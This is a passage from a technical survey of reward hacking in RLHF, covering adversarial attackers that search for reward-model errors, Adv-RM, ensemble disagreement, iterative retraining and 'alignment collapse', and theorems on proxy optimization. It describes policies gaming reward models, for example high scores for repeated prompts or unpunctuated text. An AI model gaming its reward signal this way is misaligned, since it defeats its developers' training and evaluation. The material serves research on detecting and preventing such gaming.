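The value is a poor summary of what the attacker finds. At τ = 0.1 it is close to zero, yet the attacker gives the error about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy. Someone who read 100 of the attacker's responses would have an 89 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. At τ = 0.05 the attacker almost always gives the error, but the value is only 0.31 because the penalty subtracts 0.69. An auditor should therefore look at the attacker's responses and their raw payoffs as well as the penalized objective.

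### What a clean audit rules out

The value is useful for a different purpose, which is to limit the harm from policies that developers have not trained yet. The bound that Aouad and colleagues apply to true reward also holds for the attacker's payoff. A policy whose KL divergence from the attacker's reference is K nats satisfies

mean payoff ≤ V + τK,

whatever its developers trained it on. The table's last two columns apply this formula. The true maximum in the example is 0.095 at 1 nat and 0.76 at 10 nats, so the bound can be quite tight when τ suits the distance. The most heavily penalized attacker gives the best limit for a nearby policy and no limit at all for a distant one.

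*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds that need no audit. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the mean payoff can exceed the reference average by at most √(K/2), which is 0.71 when K is 1 nat. The audit at τ = 0.1 reduces this to 0.10.

A low value also limits how common errors can be. If errors with a payoff of at least M have total reference probability p, then p is at most exp( −(M − V)/τ ). At τ = 0.1, a value of 0.002 means that errors of payoff 1 make up at most about one in 21,500 reference samples, which does not rule out the one-in-a-million error. Such errors can matter in practice because evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

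For best-of-n sampling, the factor-n bound gives a tighter limit than the KL divergence. By the factor-n bound, best-of-1000 can return the one-in-a-million error at most 0.1 percent of the time. The formula above, using the KL divergence of best-of-1000, gives a limit of about 60 percent.

Auditing policies far from the reference requires a very small τ. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained attackers with no KL penalty and found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model almost always scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish scored very low, so the high scores came from the attackers' search. A regularized attacker would probably miss such text because the reference policy gives it negligible probability. A policy trained under a similar penalty would also be unlikely to produce it, but a regularized audit can't rule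 it out for a policy trained without a penalty.

In the three-response example, we can define the attacker's payoff as the amount by which the reward model overrates a response, which is 8 for the exploit and 0 otherwise. The attacker's value at τ = β then equals the amount subtracted in the earlier lower bound on the KL-trained policy's true reward. At a coefficient of 1, this value is 1.38, and the attacker produces the exploit 75 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent for a policy trained on the proxy reward with the same coefficient. Searching directly for errors thus exposes the exploit well before ordinary training would, but computing this payoff requires knowing the true reward.

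All these limits require the exact value V or an upper bound on it. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound, because its penalized payoff is below V by τ times its KL divergence from the best attacker. At τ = 0.05, V is 0.31, but an attacker that has learned nothing has a payoff of one millionth. An unsuccessful search can therefore mean that the attacker needed more training.

The leader can also make an audit look too good. Suppose V(y) is zero for one in a hundred of its reference responses and 0.5 for the rest. With τ_L = 0.05, the leader almost always picks a response where V(y) is zero, and the value of the whole game is 0.23, while the average of V(y) over the reference responses is 0.495. Developers who want to know how well the preference models perform on a particular policy's responses should therefore use that policy as a fixed leader.

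### Training the two players

Formenti and colleagues compute the equilibrium with an algorithm they call Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent. At every step, each player mixes its current policy with its reference policy and then reweights the result exponentially. With step size η, the attacker's update is

new policy ∝ (current policy)^(1 − ητ) × ref^(ητ) × exp( ηu ).

The leader's update has the same form, with −V(y) in place of u. The leader must estimate V(y) from the current attacker, and the estimate is too low until the attacker has converged. The attacker must therefore learn faster, with a larger ητ than the leader's. When every response has its own adjustable probability, both policies converge to the equilibrium, and the bound on their distance from it is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each step.

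The language-model version uses sampled gradients, so this guarantee does not cover it. Training was often unstable until the researchers gradually raised the attacker's learning rate from the leader's rate to 2.5 times that. Both players started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and trained for 500 steps of 64 comparisons, with τ at 0.0005 and the payoff scaled to between 0 and 1.

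With τ this small, the penalty hardly restricts the search. It would lower the value of a one-in-a-million error with payoff 1 by only 0.007, and the limit on a later policy's mean payoff would rise by only 0.05 if that policy were 100 nats away. Training length restricted the search much more. The attacker wrote 32,000 responses, so even if every prompt had a one-in-a-million error, it would have had about a 3 percent chance of drawing one from the reference policy. It would have to reach errors that rare through a series of smaller improvements.

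### How well disagreement found errors

The experiments used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the oracle in place of human judges. Each of the five preference models trained on about 10,000 comparisons that the oracle had labeled. On 37,614 other comparisons, their average prediction matched the oracle 75.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was 92.0 percent in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least and 59.4 percent in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helped predict errors, though most predictions were still correct where it was highest.

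An average prediction close to 50 percent was a simpler warning sign than variance, and it worked better on these comparisons. The error rate was 47.5 percent in the tenth of comparisons with average predictions closest to 50 percent, compared with 40.6 percent in the tenth picked by variance. But closeness to 50 percent would fail as a payoff in the game, because the attacker could maximize it by copying the leader's response. With variance as the payoff, copying would gain the attacker nothing, because the preference models all give two identical responses 50 percent each, which makes the variance zero.

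Next, the researchers compared the trained players with their reference policies on new prompts. In the table, disagreement is high when the variance exceeds the 90th percentile for the reference policies' comparisons.

| Share of comparisons | Reference policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrong average prediction | 4.4% | 9.6% |
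| The same, where the oracle had a strong preference | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Wrong average prediction, at any level of disagreement | 34.3% | 19.4% |

In one high-variance comparison, the question was how many packs of cutlery, each with ten spoons, to buy to get 50 spoons. The leader reached the right answer, 5, through muddled reasoning, while the attacker gave a short, wrong answer, 17.

Training doubled the number of errors with high disagreement but reduced the number of errors overall. Of the trained players' high-disagreement comparisons, 29.7 percent were errors, compared with roughly 44 percent of the reference policies' high-disagreement comparisons and 34.3 percent of all the reference policies' comparisons. On these figures, a developer would find more errors per label by generating many comparisons with the reference policies and labeling those with the most disagreement, and the extra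 text would usually cost much less than the labels. The trained players might still find different errors, and Formenti and colleagues did not test whether correcting the errors those players found improves the preference models.

Training the leader affected the quality of the search. An attacker trained against a fixed leader met all of a prompt's checkable instructions 28.3 percent of the time, compared with 35.1 percent for one trained against a leader that adapted. This suggests that training against an adapting leader makes the attacker less likely to cause disagreement by ignoring the prompt.

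### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this by splitting each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part. With J models and independent parts,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(individual part) / J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(individual part).

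If there are five models and the shared and independent parts of each model's error both have variance 1, the average score's error has variance 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. Raising the shared part's variance to 4 raises the variance of the average score's error to 4.2 but leaves the expected disagreement at 0.8.

More analysis of the scores would not help. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, can separate true quality from shared error. A single outside judge is not quite enough to measure the shared error, because the judge's own noise looks just like an error that all the models share. Two judges with independent errors are enough.

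Language models trained in similar ways share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members all made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The five models in the ensemble-variance game all started from the same pretrained model, so they may well share errors that the attacker was not rewarded for finding.

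### Adv-RM

Adv-RM, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, uses a single attacker and feeds its finds back into training. The attacker starts from an instruction-tuned model and tries to find responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If the target scores a response above the starting model's average for that prompt, the attacker's payoff is

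target's score − λ × second model's score,

with λ between 8 and 12. Any other response gets a lower payoff. The stated payoff has no KL term, so only the starting point and the length of training keep the attacker near its reference policy.

In a test with a gold reward model, the researchers counted an attack as a success if the target scored the response above average while its gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained on the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results succeeded on 1.3 percent. The large λ was essential, since with equal weights success on the training prompts fell from 92.9 to 16.4 percent.

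The attacks also worked on leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed 100 percent of the attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent on Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79 percent on its 340-billion-parameter model. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, while Nvidia's larger model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

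Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement, weighted as in the attacker's payoff, predicts low quality. Its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 on the starting model's responses and −0.70 on the attacker's. Penalizing disagreement during ordinary training may therefore add mostly noise, even though extreme disagreement predicts errors well.

To repair the reward model, they kept only successful attacks with unusually high disagreement. They paired each with an above-average response from the starting model, labeled the attack as the worse response without asking a person to judge, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. Adding more made the results worse. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary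 one. In the test with a gold reward model, the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak, which was only slightly higher. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard RLHF.

Adv-RM, like the ensemble-variance game, misses errors that the reward models share. In the three-response example, let λ be 10 and leave the scores as they are. If the second reward model correctly scores the exploit at −5, the exploit's payoff is 3 + 50 = 53, and the attacker soon finds it. If the second model also scores it at 3, the payoff is 3 − 30 = −27. The good response has a payoff of −9, so the attacker learns to avoid the exploit.

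In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute Adv-RM's weaker results in their own tests to shared errors. Their attacker seeks high scores from one frozen reward model under a KL penalty, while a detector learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. When developers train the actual policy, the detector lowers the reward for suspicious responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, a policy trained with ordinary PPO gamed 56.9 percent of coding tasks. Adv-RM reduced this to 36.4 percent, and the new method reduced it to 18.4 percent. Retraining the reward model on the exploits the new attacker found, without the detector, gave 32.3 percent, so most of the advantage over Adv-RM came from the detector.

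## Reward models retrained on the policy's own outputs

Adv-RM repairs a reward model with an attacker's outputs, but developers can also use the policy's own. In iterative RLHF, they train the policy against the current reward model, collect new labels on its outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. A policy can then fall short of equilibrium play in a second way, by responding perfectly to the current reward model without accounting for how its outputs will change the next one.

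### Correcting one error and bringing back another

A reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on the responses in its training data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that the reward model that best fits the reference policy's responses is generally no longer the best fit once training has changed the policy's responses. Standard RLHF may therefore fail to find the optimal policy even with unlimited data.

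Retraining on new outputs does not always solve this. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model can only fit a straight line, c + s × f, where the feature f is 0 for the ordinary response, 1 for the good one and 3 for the exploit. Fitting it to reference samples that contain no exploit gives c = 0 and s = 1, which reproduces the original scores. We then train the policy to convergence at β = 0.5, label a very large sample of its outputs with their true rewards, refit the line by least squares, and train the policy again from the reference.

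| Round | Scores (ordinary, good, exploit) | Probability of good response | Probability of exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.36 | 0.198 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.92, −0.71, −3.97 | 0.004 | below 10⁻⁷ | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.36 | 0.198 | −0.63 |

The second reward model gives the exploit a very low score. Because its scores must lie on a straight line, it also has to score the good response below the ordinary one. The second policy then produces almost only ordinary responses. Its outputs contain practically no exploits, so the third reward model returns to the original scores, and the cycle repeats.

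### The steering term

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this loop as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. The policy's payoff is its expected score under the reward model that results from training on its outputs, minus the KL penalty. A change in the policy affects this payoff in two ways:

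total gradient = effect with the reward model held fixed + effect through the retrained reward model.

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which PPO and similar algorithms follow. The second is the steering term, which they leave out.

To calculate the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics. A response's influence is the direction and rate at which the reward model's fitted parameters would move if that response counted slightly more in the training data. Some of these movements raise the policy's average score and others lower it. The total gradient turns out to be an ordinary policy gradient on an effective reward,

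r(y) + g · I(y), with I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y).

Here ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the reward model's loss on response y, H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and g is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to the reward model's parameters. If the reward model minimizes half the squared difference between its score and the true reward t(y), the steering term becomes

−( r(y) − t(y) ) × k(y), with k(y) = g · H⁻¹ ∇r(y).

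The factor k(y) measures how much of a correction to y's score carries over to the policy's average score. When k(y) is positive, the steering term lowers the effective reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones.

Gauthier and colleagues call a policy myopic if its training omits the steering term. Such a policy can lead to what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors. They argue that a policy that maximizes the effective reward corrects itself and ends up better aligned.

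### When foresight helps and when it does harm

Their argument is exact in one favorable case, where the labels are true rewards, the reward model minimizes squared error to convergence, and its score includes a freely adjustable additive constant. The reward model's average error on the policy's outputs is then zero, because otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average true reward, whatever the policy does, so a foresighted policy maximizes the true reward minus the KL penalty. In the formula, k(y) is 1 for every response, so the steering term cancels the reward model's error. In the straight-line example at β = 0.5, the foresighted policy has a true reward of 0.448, while the myopic one alternates between −0.63 and 0.004.

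Without the free constant, the steering term can reward the policy for causing errors in the reward model. Suppose the score is s × f, a typical response has f = 1 and a true reward of 0, and a bad response has f = −1 and a true reward of −5. If the policy gives only typical responses, the best fit is s = 0 and the average score is 0. If it gives the bad response with probability q, the best fit is s = 5q and the average score is 5q × (1 − 2q). Ignoring the KL penalty, the average score peaks at 0.625 when q = 0.25, where the average true reward is −1.25. Lowering the bad response's score raises the typical response's score, so k is negative for the bad response and foresight favors it. This happens even though the labels are correct and the loss is convex, so those two conditions are not enough to make foresight safe.

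Real reward models usually learn from comparisons, which depend only on differences between scores and so do not determine the additive constant. Comparisons also give little information about how bad a terrible response is. Under the usual logistic model of preferences, an exploit worth −5 loses to an ordinary response worth 0 in 99.3 percent of comparisons, and an exploit worth −50 loses almost always. The reward model would receive almost the same correction in both cases.

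The source of the labels matters even more. If labelers misjudge a response in the favorable case above, the effective reward equals their label instead of the true reward. Suppose they rate the exploit at 3, and the reward model has to give the good response and the exploit the same score. The shared score protects a myopic policy from the labelers' mistake because it gives the policy no reason to favor the exploit over the good response. The policy leaves the odds between the two at 99 to 1, and at β = 0.5 its true reward is 0.43. A foresighted policy produces the exploit more often because doing so raises the shared score, and its true reward is −0.63.

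When the labels are true, foresight corrects errors that come from the reward model's limited capacity. A reward model that can score every response separately, and trains on enough examples of each, has no errors left after retraining, so the steering term is zero. In a neural-network simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, standard iterative RLHF did badly when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, but two layers of 256 largely eliminated the problem. Keeping all earlier training data also brought the small reward model close to the optimum. Enlarging a buffer of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not help consistently. The straight-line example suggests why old data can matter. Its third reward model fails because it no longer trains on the exploits from the first round.

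The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy leads to exactly one best reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in the same simulation, and it failed at every one. Where the loss curves downward in some direction, H⁻¹ reverses the correction along that direction, so the formula's sign is unreliable. This had little effect in the simulation, where the correction with H⁻¹ and a simpler one without it had an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means the same direction).

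### Foresighted policy optimization

Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for large models. The method that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), drops it and also replaces the average gradient g with the response's own gradient. The correction added to the proxy reward becomes

−γ × ( r(y) − t(y) ) × ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where γ sets its strength. This never rewards a response for being overrated. In the example with the bad response at f = −1, the exact steering term favors that response and FPO penalizes it. Good results with FPO therefore support penalizing overrated responses, and say little about policies that follow the exact steering term.

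This version of FPO also needs the true reward. Adding the correction to r(y) gives a weighted sum of the proxy and true rewards, with weights 1 − γ‖∇r(y)‖² and γ‖∇r(y)‖². In one simulation, the policy outputs a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which matter, and a linear reward model is fitted to a true reward with a single peak, where its value is 10. At the peak, the proxy reward has a weight of −0.2 and the true reward has a weight of 1.2. FPO came close to the peak, as these weights would suggest, while standard training drifted into the irrelevant dimensions.

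Gauthier and colleagues derive where the loop settles in an idealized version in which the myopic policy best-responds in every round. With the simulation's settings and initial weights of typical size, their formula gives a true reward of about 3.9. At that point, the reward model's score for the policy's action is almost exactly correct, so a developer who checked only the scores of current outputs would find nothing wrong. But its scores for nearby actions are wrong, which leaves the policy with no incentive to move toward the peak.

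The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to one prompt and was fine-tuned on one of them. The standard method selected the response with the highest proxy reward, while FPO added its correction before selecting. Lookahead, a second version of FPO, estimated the reward model's errors from recent changes in its scores, so it could select a response without the true preferences. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for common misconceptions.

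| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead version is the realistic one, and its advantage is modest (one-sided p = 0.029, with one training run per method). Its estimated errors had the right sign about 93 percent of the time.

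The "true" preferences in this experiment came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which rated each response by how probable it was under that model. FPO with access to these ratings therefore pulled the policy back toward text to which the starting model assigned high probability, much as a KL penalty would. The comparison included neither the starting model nor a run with an explicit KL penalty, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from foresight.

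### What the KL penalty does in the loop

In iterative training, a KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift before the next reward model is trained. In the straight-line example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 stops the endless cycle. The swings shrink from round to round, and the loop settles at a slope of about 0.46 and a true reward of 0.129. This is lower than the 0.142 that the original scores give at the same β without any retraining.

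Some developers measure the KL divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference. Gauthier and colleagues note that their steering term is the same either way. With this moving reference, the policy stops moving only when the retrained slope is zero, which happens where the true reward and the feature f have zero covariance. This is the peak of true reward on the logit path, 0.146. The value of β does not change where this point is, but it determines whether the loop reaches it. The loop gets there within a few rounds at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 each round overshoots and the policy never settles.

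### How often to retrain

The reward model can't learn about an exploit from the policy's outputs until the policy produces it. With 300 labels per round, exploits must make up about 1 percent of outputs for a developer to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. In the three-response example, the logit policy reaches this level at β ≈ 1.24, just before its true reward peaks. With 30 labels, the share must be 9.5 percent, and by then the true reward is −0.14. A developer who retrains more often with fewer labels each time can therefore miss a rare exploit for several rounds, unless the developer keeps the old labels and the exploit's share keeps growing.

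Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model without collecting new labels. They weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair of responses than the policy that generated them. Refitting after every policy update would be ideal but would take too much computation, so they refit after a fixed number of updates. They report significantly better results than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot reveal an exploit that is missing from the old data, and a few comparisons can dominate the fit. At β = 0.5 with the original scores, a comparison between the good response and the exploit would count 720 times as much as before.

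Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on retraining frequency in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. One version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. A second retrained after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and a third updated both the policy and its reward model after every batch. The second and third did much better than the first, and Asghari and colleagues state that the benefit grows as the interval shrinks. But the versions also differed in other ways, since the second restarted both models from scratch each time and the third did not. The paper's main result, a tenfold saving in labels, comes from a fourth version that also chose which responses to compare.

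Earlier algorithms collapsed at some point in training even though they updated after every batch. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also found that continually adapting the reward model during PPO led to faster training and better results than keeping it fixed. But in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge whose stated probabilities matched its accuracy stayed about as reliable throughout training, over 25,600 samples per run, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and answered questions that had an answer key, which leaves less room for exploits than open-ended writing. None of these studies establishes how often a developer must retrain the reward model. That probably depends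 more on how far the policy moves between rounds of retraining than on the number of updates.

### When the reward model moves first

Other researchers make the reward model the leader and the policy the follower. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another. It resembles choosing a reward for the policy when the reward model is fixed, except that the leader now learns from labels on the policy's outputs.

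In *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), the leader chooses the reward parameters that best predict people's preferences between outputs of the policy trained on that reward. The leader's gradient includes the effect of the reward parameters on those outputs. This creates its own steering problem, because the leader can improve its objective by making the policy produce outputs that are easy to compare. Even a perfect reward model has an average log-likelihood of −0.69 when the comparison is between two equally good responses, but −0.02 when it is between the good response and the exploit.

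The exact gradient requires a fully trained policy, but Chakraborty and colleagues substitute the policy after K gradient steps. This affects both the outputs the leader learns from and the estimate of how the policy would respond to a new reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, raising the exploit's score changes the converged policy's true reward at a rate of −0.087. If training stops after five of the ten exponentiated-gradient steps and the leader still uses the formula for a converged policy, it calculates −0.022. The stopped policy's actual rate is −0.011, because its probabilities respond only half as strongly to a change in score as the formula assumes.

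*PARL* proves that the squared distance from the optimal policy shrinks by a constant factor with each inner step, and that the leader's average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T after T reward updates. The second result lets the number of inner steps, K, grow as training proceeds. With a fixed K, an error that does not shrink with T could remain. The proof also assumes that the policy's objective has a unique optimum with curvature bounded away from zero. An ordinary softmax policy without regularization violates this assumption, because it approaches a full best response only as its logits go to infinity, where the curvature vanishes. A KL penalty would give the policy a finite optimum, but the policy's objective in *PARL* does not include one.

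Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives. They add the policy's shortfall, multiplied by a weight λ, to the leader's loss and train both players on the sum. To guarantee a shortfall of at most about δ, λ must be proportional to 1/δ. Computing the gradient of the shortfall requires comparing the current policy with a nearly optimal one, so every reward update needs an inner training run. Errors in this gradient matter more as λ grows. For a target accuracy ε, the average of 20λ² times the squared gradient error must stay below the sum of ε and an allowance for how much the parameters are still moving. With λ = 100, ε = 0.01 and no allowance, the typical gradient error can be at most about 0.0002.

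The number of inner steps grows only with the logarithm of λ²/ε if the inner algorithm is policy mirror descent, a multi-step relative of exponentiated gradient ascent. Regularization also helps by making the optimal policy unique.

Both methods did well in small experiments on non-language tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues report an improvement of up to 63 percent in the number of samples needed on simulated robot tasks. Shen and colleagues' method matched an earlier RLHF method on one Atari game and beat it on two.

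Sometimes the leader cannot differentiate the follower's objective because it doesn't know the follower's reward. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) estimate that reward from the follower's behavior. Many rewards can explain the same behavior in one environment, and choosing the wrong one biases the leader's gradient. But each of the leader's updates changes the environment and the follower adapts, so the leader can observe behavior in several environments. They prove that combining these observations removes the bias if the environments vary enough and the reward is linear in known features. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one that knew the follower's reward.

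Their leader controls the environment instead of a reward model, so the method does not transfer directly to RLHF. The method also assumes that the follower has fully optimized an entropy-regularized objective, and its estimates would be wrong if the follower had stopped early. A follower that stopped early on the central path would look like a converged follower with smaller rewards, so the leader would underestimate how much the follower stands to gain and how far it will move with more training.

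## Theorems that assume full optimization, tested on partial responders

Theorems about flawed rewards often assume an agent that optimizes completely. Whether their conclusions hold for a partial responder depends on what kind of result they are. Some compare the trained policy with the best possible one, some describe the direction in which training moves the policy, and some compare the trained policy with the starting policy. A developer who wants to know whether training did harm needs the last kind.

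### Effort moves to what the evaluation measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any optimized AI agent puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation misses. They adapt an economic model in which an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks.

The agent divides a budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the output's true value is Σ wᵢ gᵢ(eᵢ). One of Wang and Huang's axioms asks only that effort respond positively to the evaluation, which a partial responder can satisfy. Their proof needs much more, because it assumes that the agent exactly maximizes

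In the sum Σ vᵢ gᵢ(eᵢ), the coefficient vᵢ is a rᵢ + (1 − a) wᵢ for measured dimensions and (1 − a) wᵢ for unmeasured ones.

Here rᵢ is the evaluation's weight on dimension i, and a is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives the agent's behavior. (Wang and Huang write λ for a.)

The proof is short when there are two dimensions and the evaluation measures only the first. The best split of effort equalizes the marginal true values, w₁g₁′ and w₂g₂′, while the agent equalizes v₁g₁′ and v₂g₂′. Suppose the agent put at least as much effort into the unmeasured dimension as the best split does. Because of diminishing returns, the marginal true value there would be no higher than in the measured dimension. But the agent multiplies true value by 1 − a in the unmeasured dimension and by a larger number in the measured one, so it would gain by moving effort to the measured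 dimension. The agent must therefore put less effort into the unmeasured dimension than the best split does.

Suppose quality is the square root of effort in both dimensions, total effort is 100, w₁ = w₂ = r₁ = 1 and a = 0.5. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives a true value of 14.14. The agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent's effort in each dimension is proportional to the squared weight, so it puts 80 into the measured dimension and 20 into the other. The true value is then 13.42, about 5 percent lower.

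The theorem applies to fewer cases than its axioms suggest. The axioms require only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are dimensions, but the proof assumes that some dimensions do not affect the evaluation. A single score equal to the sum of both qualities meets that requirement, yet maximizing it produces the best split.

Wang and Huang also claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its evaluation weight is below its true weight. In the example, lowering r₁ to 0.8 still leaves 76 of the 100 units in dimension 1, because the allocation depends on how vᵢ/wᵢ compares with the same ratio in other dimensions.

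Wang and Huang also conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as an agent gains tools, but their model does not imply this. They reason that each pair of tools can interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. If evaluation grows more slowly, the share of dimensions it covers approaches zero. If we extend the example to many equal dimensions and let c be the share that the evaluation measures, the agent achieves (1 + c)/√(1 + 3c) of the best true value. As c falls from 1 to 0, this ratio drops from 1 to 0.943 at c = 1/3, then rises back to 1. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, nearly all the agent's weights are (1 − a)wᵢ, which are in the right proportions. The distortion would keep growing only if the evaluation put ever more weight on the few dimensions it still measured.

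### The same agent with a logit response

A logit responder spreads its probability over several ways of dividing effort, so the result depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a careless response (10 units of effort on each dimension) 90 percent of the time, a balanced one (50 and 50) 9 percent of the time, and a skewed one (80 and 20) 1 percent of the time. The logit policy responds to the agent's objective from the example above.

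| β | Average measured effort | Average unmeasured effort | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 13.7 | 7.10 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 11.60 |
| 1 | 53.9 | 44.2 | 13.84 |
| 0.25 | 65.7 | 34.3 | 13.76 |
| 0.1 | 79.2 | 20.8 | 13.44 |
| Full best response | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |

Unmeasured effort more than triples before it declines, because careless responses are poor on both dimensions and training removes them first. Even the full best response puts more effort into the unmeasured dimension than the untrained policy does, and its true value is almost twice as high. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the agent only with the best split.

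The claim about unmeasured effort can fail when the policy only partially responds to its reward model. If the reference policy usually spends 20 units of effort on the measured dimension and 80 on the unmeasured one, a lightly trained policy still spends more than 50 on the unmeasured one.

The claim that the agent falls short of the ideal always holds here, but trivially, because a logit policy sometimes gives inferior responses even when it trains on perfect scores. A fairer standard is a policy trained on the true reward at the same β. By the identity for the penalized objective, training on the proxy lowers the true penalized objective by β times the KL divergence between the two trained policies. This loss is positive at every β unless the reward model overrates every response by the same amount. In the three-response example, the loss is 0.025 at β = 2 and 1.48 at β = 0.5.

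### Incomplete proxies driven to their limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a harsher conclusion in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the proxy includes only some of these attributes. They assume "complete optimization", meaning that the proxy eventually comes arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has no upper bound.

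They prove that true utility then eventually falls below any given level. This requires that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough and that, for any utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable.

One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

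Suppose the two attributes the proxy counts start at 1 and the other two at 7, that none can fall below zero, and that the system treats the attributes within each pair equally. Utility starts at 16, rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, and falls to 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum. Utility falls below 16 only when the proxy exceeds 14, which is 99 percent of the proxy's maximum, so a system that stopped before then would do no net harm. But if all four attributes started at 5, any increase in the proxy would lower utility.

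The claim that utility falls without limit fails at a fixed β if the proxy scores are bounded and the reference policy's average utility is finite. If the scores span a range B, the policy's average shortfall from the best utility is at most exp(B/β) times the reference policy's, and this bound becomes infinite only as β goes to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that limited optimization can be safe. Suppose the designer builds the proxy from the attributes where a unit of resources adds the most utility, and the optimizer wastes nothing. Every sufficiently small improvement in the proxy then improves true utility. In the recommendation example, those attributes are initially revenue and engagement, where a unit of resources adds seven times as much utility as in the other two. The guarantee ends when a unit adds the same utility in all four, and the designer must then change the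 proxy or stop optimizing.

Without the assumption about waste, even a tiny amount of optimization can do great harm. A system could raise revenue slightly while destroying community well-being, even though the destruction adds no revenue. Weak optimization is therefore safe only if the system raises the proxy in a reasonably direct way.

### When a proxy is hackable at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define optimization as any search that tends to move toward higher proxy reward, and do not assume that the agent finds an optimum. They call a proxy hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

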